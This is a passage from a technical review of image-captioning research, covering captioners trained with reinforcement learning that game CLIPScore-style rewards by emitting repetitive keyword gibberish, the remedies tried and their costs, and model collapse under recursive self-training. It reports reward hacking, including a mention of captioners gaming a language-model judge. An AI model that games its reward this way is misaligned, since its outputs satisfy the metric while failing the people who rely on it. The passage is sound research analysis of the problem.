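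Good captions also repeat words like "a". Before SCST, the captioner with RN50 features averaged 1.5 repeated words per caption, with a CLIPScore of 0.743 and a CIDEr of 109.8. SCST raised its CLIPScore by 0.061 and its repeated words to nearly twelve per caption. It then repeated more words than the ViT-L/14 captioner but passed the grammar test far more often, so neither the repetition count nor the grammar test is enough alone to measure fluency.

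Some of the other scores fell only slightly or even rose despite the damage. With RN50 features, SPICE rose from 20.3 to 21.2. With ViT-L/14 features, RefCLIPScore fell from 0.811 to 0.793, although the classifier accepted only 2.6% of the captions.

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) report in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* that the captioner appeared to game CLIPScore or PAC-S "within a few steps". With PAC-S as the reward, the early captions are still readable. In the DiCO experiments, a caption for a rainy street after 10,000 steps twice mentions people walking but makes sense. After 100,000 steps, it ends in "surface poles surface poles", and "surface poles" also appears in the captions for a frisbee game, a motorcycle and a pizza.

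Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, trained a captioner on a score from a compressed version of CLIP. The captioner repeated visual keywords and neglected articles and prepositions. Its score, multiplied by 100, was 82.3, compared with 76.3 after CIDEr training, but its CIDEr was only 47.2, compared with 114.5. When the captioner was trained on the reference-based version of the score, which works like RefCLIPScore, CIDEr rose to 79.1, still far below the result of CIDEr training, and the original score barely changed, at 82.2.

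### What the remedies cost

Researchers have tried four main remedies: adding a grammar term to the reward, mixing in CIDEr, keeping the captioner close to the original model, and retraining the scoring model. The table shows how much of the CLIPScore gain each remedy kept. In the first row, training on CLIPScore alone raised the score by 0.102 over imitation, and adding a grammar term reduced that gain to 0.035, or 34% of the original.

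| Remedy | CLIPScore after imitation | Trained on CLIPScore alone | With the remedy | Gain kept | CIDEr with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar term (Cho and colleagues) | 0.758 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 34% | 71.0 |
| CIDEr in the reward (Cho and colleagues) | 0.758 | 0.860 | 0.772 | 14% | 124.6 |
| Staying close (DiCO, ViT-B/32) | 0.755 | 0.851 | 0.825 | 73% | 81.7 |
| Retrained judge (Self-Cap, ViT-B/32) | 0.755 | 0.851 | 0.800 | 47% | 81.4 |

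A smaller gain isn't necessarily a loss to the reader, because some of the original gain came from words like "motion" and "stance".

### A grammar term

Cho and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to estimate the probability that a caption is grammatical. Human captions served as good examples. For bad examples, a program damaged those captions in one of five ways, which the zebra caption can illustrate:

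| Damage | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Copy one to three neighbouring words to other places | a man is riding a zebra in zebra the snow |
| Remove one to three neighbouring words | a man is riding a zebra in the |
| Insert up to three random words | a man is riding bottle a zebra in the snow |
| Replace up to three words with random ones | a man is under a zebra in the snow |
| Shuffle all the words | zebra the riding snow a in man a is |

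No one had to label captions by hand, but the automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Removing "in the snow" or replacing "zebra" with "horse" leaves a grammatical sentence, yet the network would learn to treat it as ungrammatical.

They trained the text encoder and the new network together, while continuing CLIP's usual training on matching images and captions. The reward for the captioner was then

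2 × CLIPScore + probability that the caption is grammatical

The grammar term can outweigh the broken captions' entire gain in CLIPScore. Their advantage over imitation was 0.102, which adds 0.204 in this formula, while going from certainly grammatical to certainly ungrammatical subtracts 1.

Adding the grammar term raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.860 to 0.793. In the later Self-Cap comparison, the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone averaged 5.6 repeated words per caption. The one trained with the grammar term averaged 1.5, about as many as a captioner trained only by imitation. This is good evidence that the term reduced the repetition.

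The evidence for grammar more broadly is weaker. The new airport caption, "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", is grammatical, but planes don't park on terminals. Another caption describes a single zebra as "standing together". Human raters compared the new captions with the CIDEr-trained captioner's on 50 images and preferred the new ones overall by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. They also judged background, objects, attributes and relations, but not fluency.

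### Mixing in CIDEr

Adding CIDEr to the reward penalizes gibberish, because repeated keywords match few longer n-grams and excess length lowers the score. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, this addition restored CIDEr almost completely but kept only 14% of the gain in CLIPScore.

The different scales of the two scores probably explain this. SCST acts on differences in reward, and CIDEr varies much more than CLIPScore from caption to caption, so differences in the sum of the two scores come mostly from CIDEr. In the earlier fire hydrant example, two models' captions differed by 0.66 on CIDEr's original scale, while training on CLIPScore alone raised the average CLIPScore by only about 0.1.

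Li and colleagues varied the weights and found that they hardly mattered. The paper's formula and table disagree about which score each weight applies to, but the results make the order clear:

| Weight on L-CLIPScore | L-CLIPScore | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CIDEr alone) | 76.3 | 114.5 | 33.9 |
| 0.3 | 77.3 | 116.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 115.3 | 34.4 |
| 0.7 | 78.0 | 116.7 | 34.6 |
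| 1 (L-CLIPScore alone) | 82.3 | 47.2 | 18.3 |

Even a 30% share for CIDEr prevented the collapse, and every mixture scored slightly higher on CIDEr than training on CIDEr alone. The mixtures scored 4.3 to 5.0 points lower on L-CLIPScore than training on L-CLIPScore alone. The evidence that fluency was restored consists of n-gram scores and a few example captions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Distinctive Image Captioning via CLIP Guided Group Optimization*, put far more weight on CLIP. Their CLIP-based reward is the caption's similarity to its own image minus its average similarity to five similar images. With a weight of 10 on this reward and 0.1 on CIDEr, the CIDEr score fell only from 130.0 to 121.7. Without CIDEr in the reward, the score fell to 17.4, and one caption contained "with lit candles with lit candles in a restaurant with lit candles with". They didn't report ordinary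 CLIPScore, but CLIP identified 21.3% of images from their captions before this training, 28.1% after training with both rewards and 32.8% after training without CIDEr.

A mixed reward can also bring back the unfinished endings that training on CIDEr can cause. None of these three projects counted them in the captions from models trained with mixed rewards.

### Staying close to the original model

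A captioner trained by imitation already writes reasonable English, so training can penalize it for moving too far from its original probabilities. With such a penalty, the ideal captioner follows this rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

A larger β keeps the captioner closer to the original. Suppose the reward is CLIPScore itself and β is 0.2, the value in DiCO's main experiments. If one caption scores 0.10 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A string of keywords with that advantage that was a million times less likely than a normal sentence under the original model would still be about 600,000 times less likely after training.

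DiCO applies this idea without reinforcement learning. The captioner generates its five most promising captions for an image. Training then makes the caption with the highest CLIPScore more probable relative to the other four, measuring changes against the original model. Captions that score far below the best one get more weight. DiCO's reward comes from these comparisons, so its scale differs from that of the worked example.

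DiCO's CLIPScore was slightly lower than SCST's with ViT-B/32 features (0.825 against 0.851) and with ViT-L/14 (0.837 against 0.865). With RN50, DiCO scored higher, 0.815 against 0.804. That comparison is a little unfair to SCST, because the researchers stopped each run at its best RefCLIPScore, and SCST could have raised CLIPScore further.

DiCO also has the most direct evidence of restored fluency. Its captions averaged 1.6 to 1.9 repeated words, close to the level after imitation training, and the grammar classifier accepted about 95% of them. The comparison gives no acceptance rate for human captions or for the captioner before this training, so we don't know whether 95% is normal.

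In a user study by Moratelli and colleagues, people chose the more correct of two captions, considering both grammar and consistency with the image. Counting ties as half, they preferred Cho and colleagues' CLIPScore-only captioner to a version of DiCO trained on PAC-S 17.9% of the time, and preferred the captioner with the grammar term to the same DiCO model 36.7% of the time. This is indirect evidence that the grammar term helped, but the results don't measure fluency separately because the question combined grammar with accuracy.

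DiCO may also help with the unfinished endings that captioners produce when trained to raise CIDEr. With CIDEr as the reward, a captioner trained with SCST wrote "Four containers of food with carrots and a", while one trained with DiCO wrote "Four plastic containers filled with different types of food". DiCO scored 143.5 to 144.2 on CIDEr, depending on β, and SCST scored 143.3.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) had already used a related defence in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*. They left the language model GPT-2 unchanged and trained only a small network that turns an image into ten vectors as input to GPT-2. The reward combined CLIP similarity with a penalty for departing from the original GPT-2 and a bonus for text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. Because that bonus could encourage repetition, the reward also penalised repetition. Their COCO comparison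 doesn't include CLIPScore, so it doesn't show how much the defence lowers that score.

### Retraining the judge

Self-Cap changes CLIP instead of restraining the captioner. Moratelli and colleagues first trained captioners on the reference-based versions of CLIPScore and PAC-S and got the usual repetitive captions. They then retrained CLIP to rate each image as more similar to its human caption than to these repetitive ones, and used the retrained CLIP as the reward for SCST.

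With ViT-B/32 features, this training produced an original CLIPScore of 0.800 and a CIDEr of 81.4, compared with 0.851 and 1.1 for a captioner trained directly on the original CLIPScore. Captions averaged 2.6 repeated words, compared with 11.2 after direct training and 1.5 after imitation. Repeated two-word phrases were still about five times as common as after imitation (0.48 against 0.09 per caption). Fluency therefore probably improved a great deal without recovering fully, though the paper has no human ratings to confirm this.

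The choice of bad examples affected CIDEr. When Moratelli and colleagues retrained CLIP on human captions damaged by a program, CIDEr reached only 41.2, and adding such captions to the self-generated ones lowered it from 81.4 to 60.4. A captioner's real mistakes seem to be better training material than artificial ones, at least for this method. Cho and colleagues also trained their grammar term on artificially damaged captions, yet it brought repetition back to its level after imitation training. Their model had a separate output for grammar, whereas Self-Cap uses a single similarity score for both grammar and content.

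A retrained scoring model detects only the ways of inflating the score that appear in its training data. Self-Cap collected these examples from earlier captioners, and the new captioner may learn to inflate its score in other ways. The remaining repetition could be a sign of this.

### Are the captions simply richer than the references?

Several of these papers argue that CIDEr falls partly because the captions contain correct details that no reference mentions. This is plausible, since unmatched details and extra length both lower CIDEr. A CIDEr of 1 or 3 therefore doesn't by itself prove that the writing is bad.

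The argument fits Zhang and colleagues' mixed reward well. CIDEr fell by 8 points, but the captions became more useful. For one photograph, the new caption mentions a brick building behind a man on a motorcycle, which none of the references mention. Zhang and colleagues also asked people, rather than CLIP, to use a caption to find the right image among 20 similar images. They ranked the right image first 31.7% of the time with the new captions, compared with 21.9% with captions from the CIDEr-trained captioner. In direct comparisons, they judged the new caption more accurate in 16.7% of cases and less accurate in 3.0%, with the rest ties.

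It also partly fits Cho and colleagues' captioner with the grammar term. One of its captions mentions a blue sign on a street, a detail missing from the references. They collected a new set of references, FineCapEval, whose writers had to describe the background, the objects and the relations between them. The ranking by CIDEr then changed:

| Reward | CIDEr, COCO references | CIDEr, detailed references | Object words found |
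|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 12.8 | 23.1% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 13.9 | 26.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 19.3 | 25.5% |

The captioner with the grammar term scored 54 points below the CIDEr-trained one on COCO, but well above it when the references were detailed. Some of the gap on COCO must therefore come from the references rather than the captions.

The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone mentioned at least as many of the objects as the one with the grammar term, but it scored 13.9 against detailed references, compared with 19.3. If extra detail were its only problem, the two should have scored about the same. The object figures can also be high for gibberish, because they ignore word order and repetition. The published code even counts a word as found if its letters occur inside another word, such as "car" in "carpet".

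Extra detail can't explain twelve repeated words per caption or "motion stance ear stance" either. The CLIPScore-trained captioner's caption for the street with the blue sign starts out more detailed than most of the references, mentioning a restaurant, a blue advertisement and a red brick building, but it ends with the nonsense phrase "motion stance p".

A change in style can also lower CIDEr, even without extra detail. Yu and colleagues got a CIDEr of 29.1 with ordinary GPT-2 and 78.2 after training it on COCO captions. The training didn't include the images, so GPT-2 learned how COCO's writers phrase captions but not which caption belonged to which picture.

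### Rewards for longer captions

These experiments used small captioners that write a sentence or two. Newer projects train multimodal language models to write detailed descriptions, often with a different reward. According to *CCCaption* (2026), the recent method CapRL rewards captions that help answer questions about the image, partly to stop captioners from gaming a language model that acts as judge. *CCCaption* also lists overly long captions and severe hallucinations among the problems reinforcement learning has caused.

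*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between a narrow reward and readable text. CapRL made a model's captions three times as long. The model's score on questions answered from those captions rose from 70.0 to 82.6, but the captions' score in head-to-head preference judgments fell from −34.0 to −50.6.

Ye and colleagues instead rewarded captions for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing, which a language model rated for clarity, fluency and coherence. A caption that was much too long or too short received no writing reward. They put the rewards on a common scale before adding them, which keeps any one from dominating as CIDEr does in a simple mixture. The preference score rose to −3.8, but the question-answering score was 75.0, so more than half of CapRL's gain in usefulness was lost.

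## A captioner trained repeatedly on its own captions

Some of a captioner's scores can rise while others fall, even when it isn't trained to maximize any of them. Hu, Rostami and Thomason had a captioner describe 1,000 COCO images, trained it on those descriptions, and repeated this on the same images for ten generations. CIDEr and CLIPScore rose at first, while BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and SPICE fell sharply.

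Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output usually damages it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Each model's errors enter the next model's training data. The models first lose rare words and events, and later produce output that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety.

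The captioner was BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a large language model. Hu and colleagues updated all of its parameters. Each generation had 2,000 training steps with 16 captions per step, or 32,000 captions in total, so the model was trained on each of its 1,000 captions about 32 times before it generated the next set.

They ran two controls. One trained on human captions of the same images. The other trained in every generation on captions from the original BLIP-2, which separates the effect of machine-written captions from the effect of repeating the loop. These are the results of recursive fine-tuning on COCO evaluation images:

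| Measure | Change over ten generations |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Rose through generation 3, then fell |
| CIDEr | Rose through generation 5, then fell |
| BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L, SPICE | Fell more sharply than in the controls |
| Vocabulary | Ended about 200 tokens above the human-caption control and 100 above the original-BLIP-2 control |
| Perplexity | Rose steeply |

Some of these changes also occurred without the loop. The two controls differ from each other by about half of the vocabulary gap, and CLIPScore also rose in the original-BLIP-2 control, peaking after one generation.

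### Text-only loops

In most text-only experiments, variety shrinks. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, trained a language model on its own news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories for six rounds. The share of distinct three-word sequences in the stories fell from 44.2% to 38.6%, compared with 70.6% for human stories, and the variety of sentence structures fell by more than half. Variety fell faster when they discarded the least grammatical fifth of the training text in each round.

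Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, show mathematically why this happens. Suppose a model learns the next word in a given context by copying the word frequencies in n training examples. Let S be the chance that two words drawn for that context are the same. After m generations, its expected value is

S(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S(0))

With ten equally likely words and 100 examples per generation, S rises from 0.10 to 0.19 in ten generations. A word missing from one generation's sample can never return, so the model eventually produces only one word in that context.

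This calculation leaves out a source of error that works in the opposite direction. A neural network gives some probability to words that don't belong, and any it samples become training data for the next generation. Shumailov and colleagues saw both effects. Later models mostly generated text that was more probable under the first model, but also a growing amount that the first model would almost never have produced. One ninth-generation text lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

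Which effect dominates depends heavily on how the model chooses its words. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran the same loop on Wikipedia text with six methods of choosing words. Plain sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities, while a temperature of 0.9 makes probable words slightly more probable. In the table, diversity is high when a text rarely repeats its two- to four-word sequences, and MAUVE measures similarity to human text, with a maximum of 100.

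| Model and method | Diversity, generation 0 → 9 | MAUVE, generation 0 → 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 |
| SmolLM2, plain sampling | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |

With plain sampling, GPT-2's text became more varied and much worse, much as the captioner's did. Hu and colleagues think that varied images push the captions toward greater variety, but GPT-2 had no images. Their captioner used a temperature of 1.0, which on its own would mean plain sampling. They also list a beam size of four, a setting for a search that favours probable sentences, and don't explain how they combined the two. The method of choosing words could therefore explain at least part of the contrast with earlier text-only results.

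The contrast in perplexity is even less certain. Hu and colleagues describe their rising perplexity as the opposite of what happens in language models. But in text-only loops, perplexity on human-written text normally rises too, while the perplexity of most generated text falls. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), perplexity on human-written text after five generations was 2.13 times that of controls trained on real text for one model and 1.46 times for another. The captioning paper doesn't define its perplexity measure, so the rise could mean that BLIP-2 became worse at predicting human captions or that it became less certain about its own, and only the second would be unusual.

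### The explanation for the diverging scores

Hu and colleagues explain the scores in three steps:

1. Recursive training made the captions less grammatical and less detailed.
2. It also made them match the objects in the images better.
3. CIDEr and CLIPScore are less sensitive to grammar than the other scores, so the better match offset the damage for a while.

There is little evidence for the first step. The paper prints example captions and describes them as having "reduced grammatical coherence", but it does not measure grammar with a classifier, an error count or human ratings. The same description also presents the later captions as more detailed, whereas the explanation for CIDEr includes a loss of detail.

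Otherwise, the evidence for worse grammar comes from the scores. Hu and colleagues infer from the smaller drop in CIDEr that the captions kept their meaning but lost fluency, then explain the smaller drop by the loss of fluency. This reasoning is circular without a separate measure of grammar.

The examples make it likely that some later captions were ungrammatical, but they don't show how many each generation had. If most captions still read well at generation 5, the rise in CIDEr up to that point would not be a case of a score rising while fluency fell.

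### Were the objects really matched better?

The second step relies mainly on CLIPScore. Its early rise is consistent with better object matching, but CLIPScore can also rise when a caption names an object without saying anything sensible about it. Hu and colleagues didn't count how many objects the captions named correctly, though Rohrbach and colleagues did so for captioners trained on CIDEr.

CLIPScore peaked at generation 3, but CIDEr kept rising until generation 5. A better match between image and caption, at least as CLIP measures it, can't explain that later rise.

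SPICE is a bigger problem for the explanation because it doesn't directly penalize bad grammar. If the captioner had become better at naming objects, SPICE should have risen, other things being equal.

The deliberately absurd caption "zebra snow fence frost coat hill ridge trail tree" scores 1.1 on CIDEr-D against the reference "a man is riding a zebra in the snow", compared with 0.96 for the fluent caption about a horse in a field. These scores use the earlier weights and a weight of 3 for each additional word. The absurd caption scores lower than the horse caption on BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Both results match the pattern in the experiment. But if the parser finds all nine nouns, the absurd caption scores higher on SPICE, at 0.29 compared with 0.20. Better content words with worse grammar can therefore explain every change in the experiment except the fall in SPICE.

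There are at least three ways to explain that fall:

- The parser may have failed on broken sentences and extracted the wrong facts. This would support the claim about grammar, though only indirectly.
- The captions may have contained more correct details that the references don't mention. Suppose a caption has five facts, three of which match, and the references have ten. SPICE is 0.40. Adding five true but unmatched facts lowers it to 0.30.
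- The content may simply have become less accurate, which would contradict the second step.

### CIDEr's response to bad grammar

The third step is well supported for CLIPScore, which barely responds to word order in some tests, but the support is much weaker for CIDEr. When Cui and colleagues shuffled the words of human captions, CIDEr-D fell more than METEOR, ROUGE-L or SPICE. In Caglayan and colleagues' test, removing every "a" lowered CIDEr far more than METEOR.

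CIDEr was also very low for the gibberish that CLIPScore training produced. It rose sharply when *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* added a grammar term and when Moratelli and colleagues used a retrained judge. The captions in these comparisons differed in more than grammar, but the results give little sign that CIDEr ignores broken wording.

CIDEr is less sensitive than BLEU-4 to most of this damage, which can help explain why the two scores diverged. But lower sensitivity can't easily explain why CIDEr rose while METEOR, ROUGE-L and SPICE fell. For that to happen, the captions must have changed in some way that raises CIDEr but not the other three scores.

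Shorter captions could plausibly explain the early rise in CIDEr. The original BLIP-2's captions were significantly longer than COCO's, and because of CIDEr-D's length penalty, cutting captions from eight words too long to four words too long could nearly double their score without any improvement in content. METEOR could fall at the same time, because it gives more weight to recall. Shorter captions wouldn't normally lower BLEU's precisions, though, so the fall in BLEU-4 would need another cause, such as new wording. Length is less likely to explain the later decline in CIDEr, because Hu and colleagues describe the average lengths as similar when they discuss it.

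Another possibility is that the captioner began using more specific words. CIDEr gives rare words far more weight than METEOR or ROUGE-L does, so a captioner that correctly wrote "zebra" more often but matched fewer ordinary words could gain on CIDEr and lose on the other two. This would be a real improvement in content, but SPICE should then have reflected some of it.

### BLEU-4 close to zero

After ten generations, BLEU-4 was 0.017, compared with 0.217 for human captions. Hu and colleagues also tried several variations on the loop:

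| Training data | BLEU-4 at generation 10 |
|---|---|
| The captioner's own latest captions | 0.017 ± 0.012 |
| Its own captions, generated at two temperatures | 0.024 ± 0.014 |
| Its own captions, paired with new images from a frozen image generator | 0.032 ± 0.018 |
| The original BLIP-2's captions in every generation | 0.039 ± 0.0012 |
| Its own captions mixed with those of another captioner, MiniCPM | 0.071 |

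The control without recursion ended very low, at 0.039, so most of the distance from human captions comes from something other than recursion, probably the length and style of BLIP-2's original captions or long training on a small set of them. Recursion can account for the further drop from 0.039 to 0.017.

That drop is probably real. If the ± values are standard deviations across ten groups of 200 images, as in the paper's graphs, the mean of 0.017 has a standard error of about 0.004. The difference between one and two temperatures, 0.007, is too small to distinguish from chance. These calculations account only for variation between images. Hu and colleagues don't report repeating the ten-generation training, which could produce different results each time.

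A score this low also depends on very few matches. For example, 200 captions of twelve words each contain 1,800 four-word sequences. If 30% of single words, 5% of pairs and 1% of three-word sequences match, a single four-word match in the whole group gives a BLEU-4 of 0.017, two give 0.020, and none gives zero. At this level, the score mainly shows that the captions and references share almost no phrases. It is a poor measure of how bad the captions are, because a fluent captioner with a very different style could also score close to zero.

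The best-supported result is that repeating the loop lowered BLEU-4 below the level reached by training on the original machine captions, while CLIPScore and CIDEr temporarily rose. The example captions suggest that some fluency was probably lost, and CLIPScore may have risen anyway because it responds weakly to grammar. The experiment doesn't show that the captions named objects more accurately or that insensitivity to grammar caused the rise in CIDEr.

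### How to separate the explanations

A follow-up experiment could start with a captioner already trained on human COCO captions, so its captions match the references in length and style before the loop begins. It should keep both controls and repeat the whole loop from several random starting points. Every generation would caption the same test images, so researchers could compare each image's captions across generations.

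People would then rate the captions for grammar without seeing the images or knowing which generation wrote them. If the share of captions with a grammatical error rose from 10% to 20%, about 200 captions from each generation would be enough to detect the change 80% of the time. Using COCO's labels to count the correct and incorrect objects named in the captions would test the second step directly.

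To isolate grammar, an editor could correct the grammar of the later captions while leaving their content words alone, and researchers could score both versions. They should also compare captions of equal length and report BLEU's four precisions separately. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Single-word precision | Four-word precision | Effect of correcting the grammar |
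|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar got worse, objects got better | Steady or higher | Much lower | BLEU-4 recovers much more than CIDEr |
| Wording changed, grammar stayed good | Lower | Much lower | Almost none |
| Captions moved closer to the references' length | Depends on the words removed | Depends on the words removed | Almost none, and the rise in CIDEr disappears at equal length |
| SPICE's parser failed on bad sentences | Steady | Much lower | SPICE recovers |

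More than one explanation could be true, and the corrected captions would help show how much each contributes. Rerunning the loop without images, but with the same language model and sampling method, would also test whether images cause the vocabulary to grow.

### Other loops with images and captions

Nobody appears to have repeated the captioning experiment with a proper measure of grammar. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes falling entropy and fewer distinct n-grams as consistent signs of collapse across types of model. A check based on those signs would probably have missed the damage to BLIP-2, because its vocabulary was growing.

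*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) mentions earlier experiments with synthetic data in which performance on COCO captioning fell steadily. Those experiments were about how image generators affect future datasets, so they don't test whether a captioner's grammar gets worse when it is trained on its own captions.

When Hu and colleagues trained the captioner and an image generator on each other's output, BLEU-4 ended at 0.009, compared with 0.032 when the image generator stayed frozen. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) analyses a similar pair of models mathematically. Its text model chooses from a fixed list of texts, so a text can become rarer but not ungrammatical. The analysis may therefore help explain a loss of variety, but it can't explain a loss of fluency.

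Retraining a model on its own captions can also improve it. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *VILA²*, had a vision-language model write new captions for its training images, retrained it from scratch on them, and repeated the process. Its accuracy on questions about images rose from 61.6% with the original web captions to 62.5%, 63.5% and 63.7% after the first, second and third rounds. A fourth round brought no further gain. GPT-4V and Gemini judged the captions from later rounds to be better.

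Several features of this loop probably helped. The original web captions averaged only 12 words, so the model's captions of more than 100 words could add a lot of detail. Retraining from scratch prevented damage to the model's parameters from accumulating. Fang and colleagues also found that keeping the human text alongside the new captions helped. In a one-round test, using the new captions alone lowered the score on POPE, a test for imagined objects, from 84.2 to 81.0, while using both kinds of text raised it to 85.0.

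Text-only research also supports keeping human data. Seddik and colleagues found that mixing in enough human data can prevent complete collapse. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate and trained each generation on a fixed-size subset. The models got worse slowly rather than explosively.

The captions in *VILA²* suggest that content can drift even when the English stays good. For a photograph of Boris Johnson on a bicycle, the first-round caption describes a blue suit, the second a gray jacket and the third a black jacket. All three are fluent, and the third adds that the scene has "a sense of joy and freedom".
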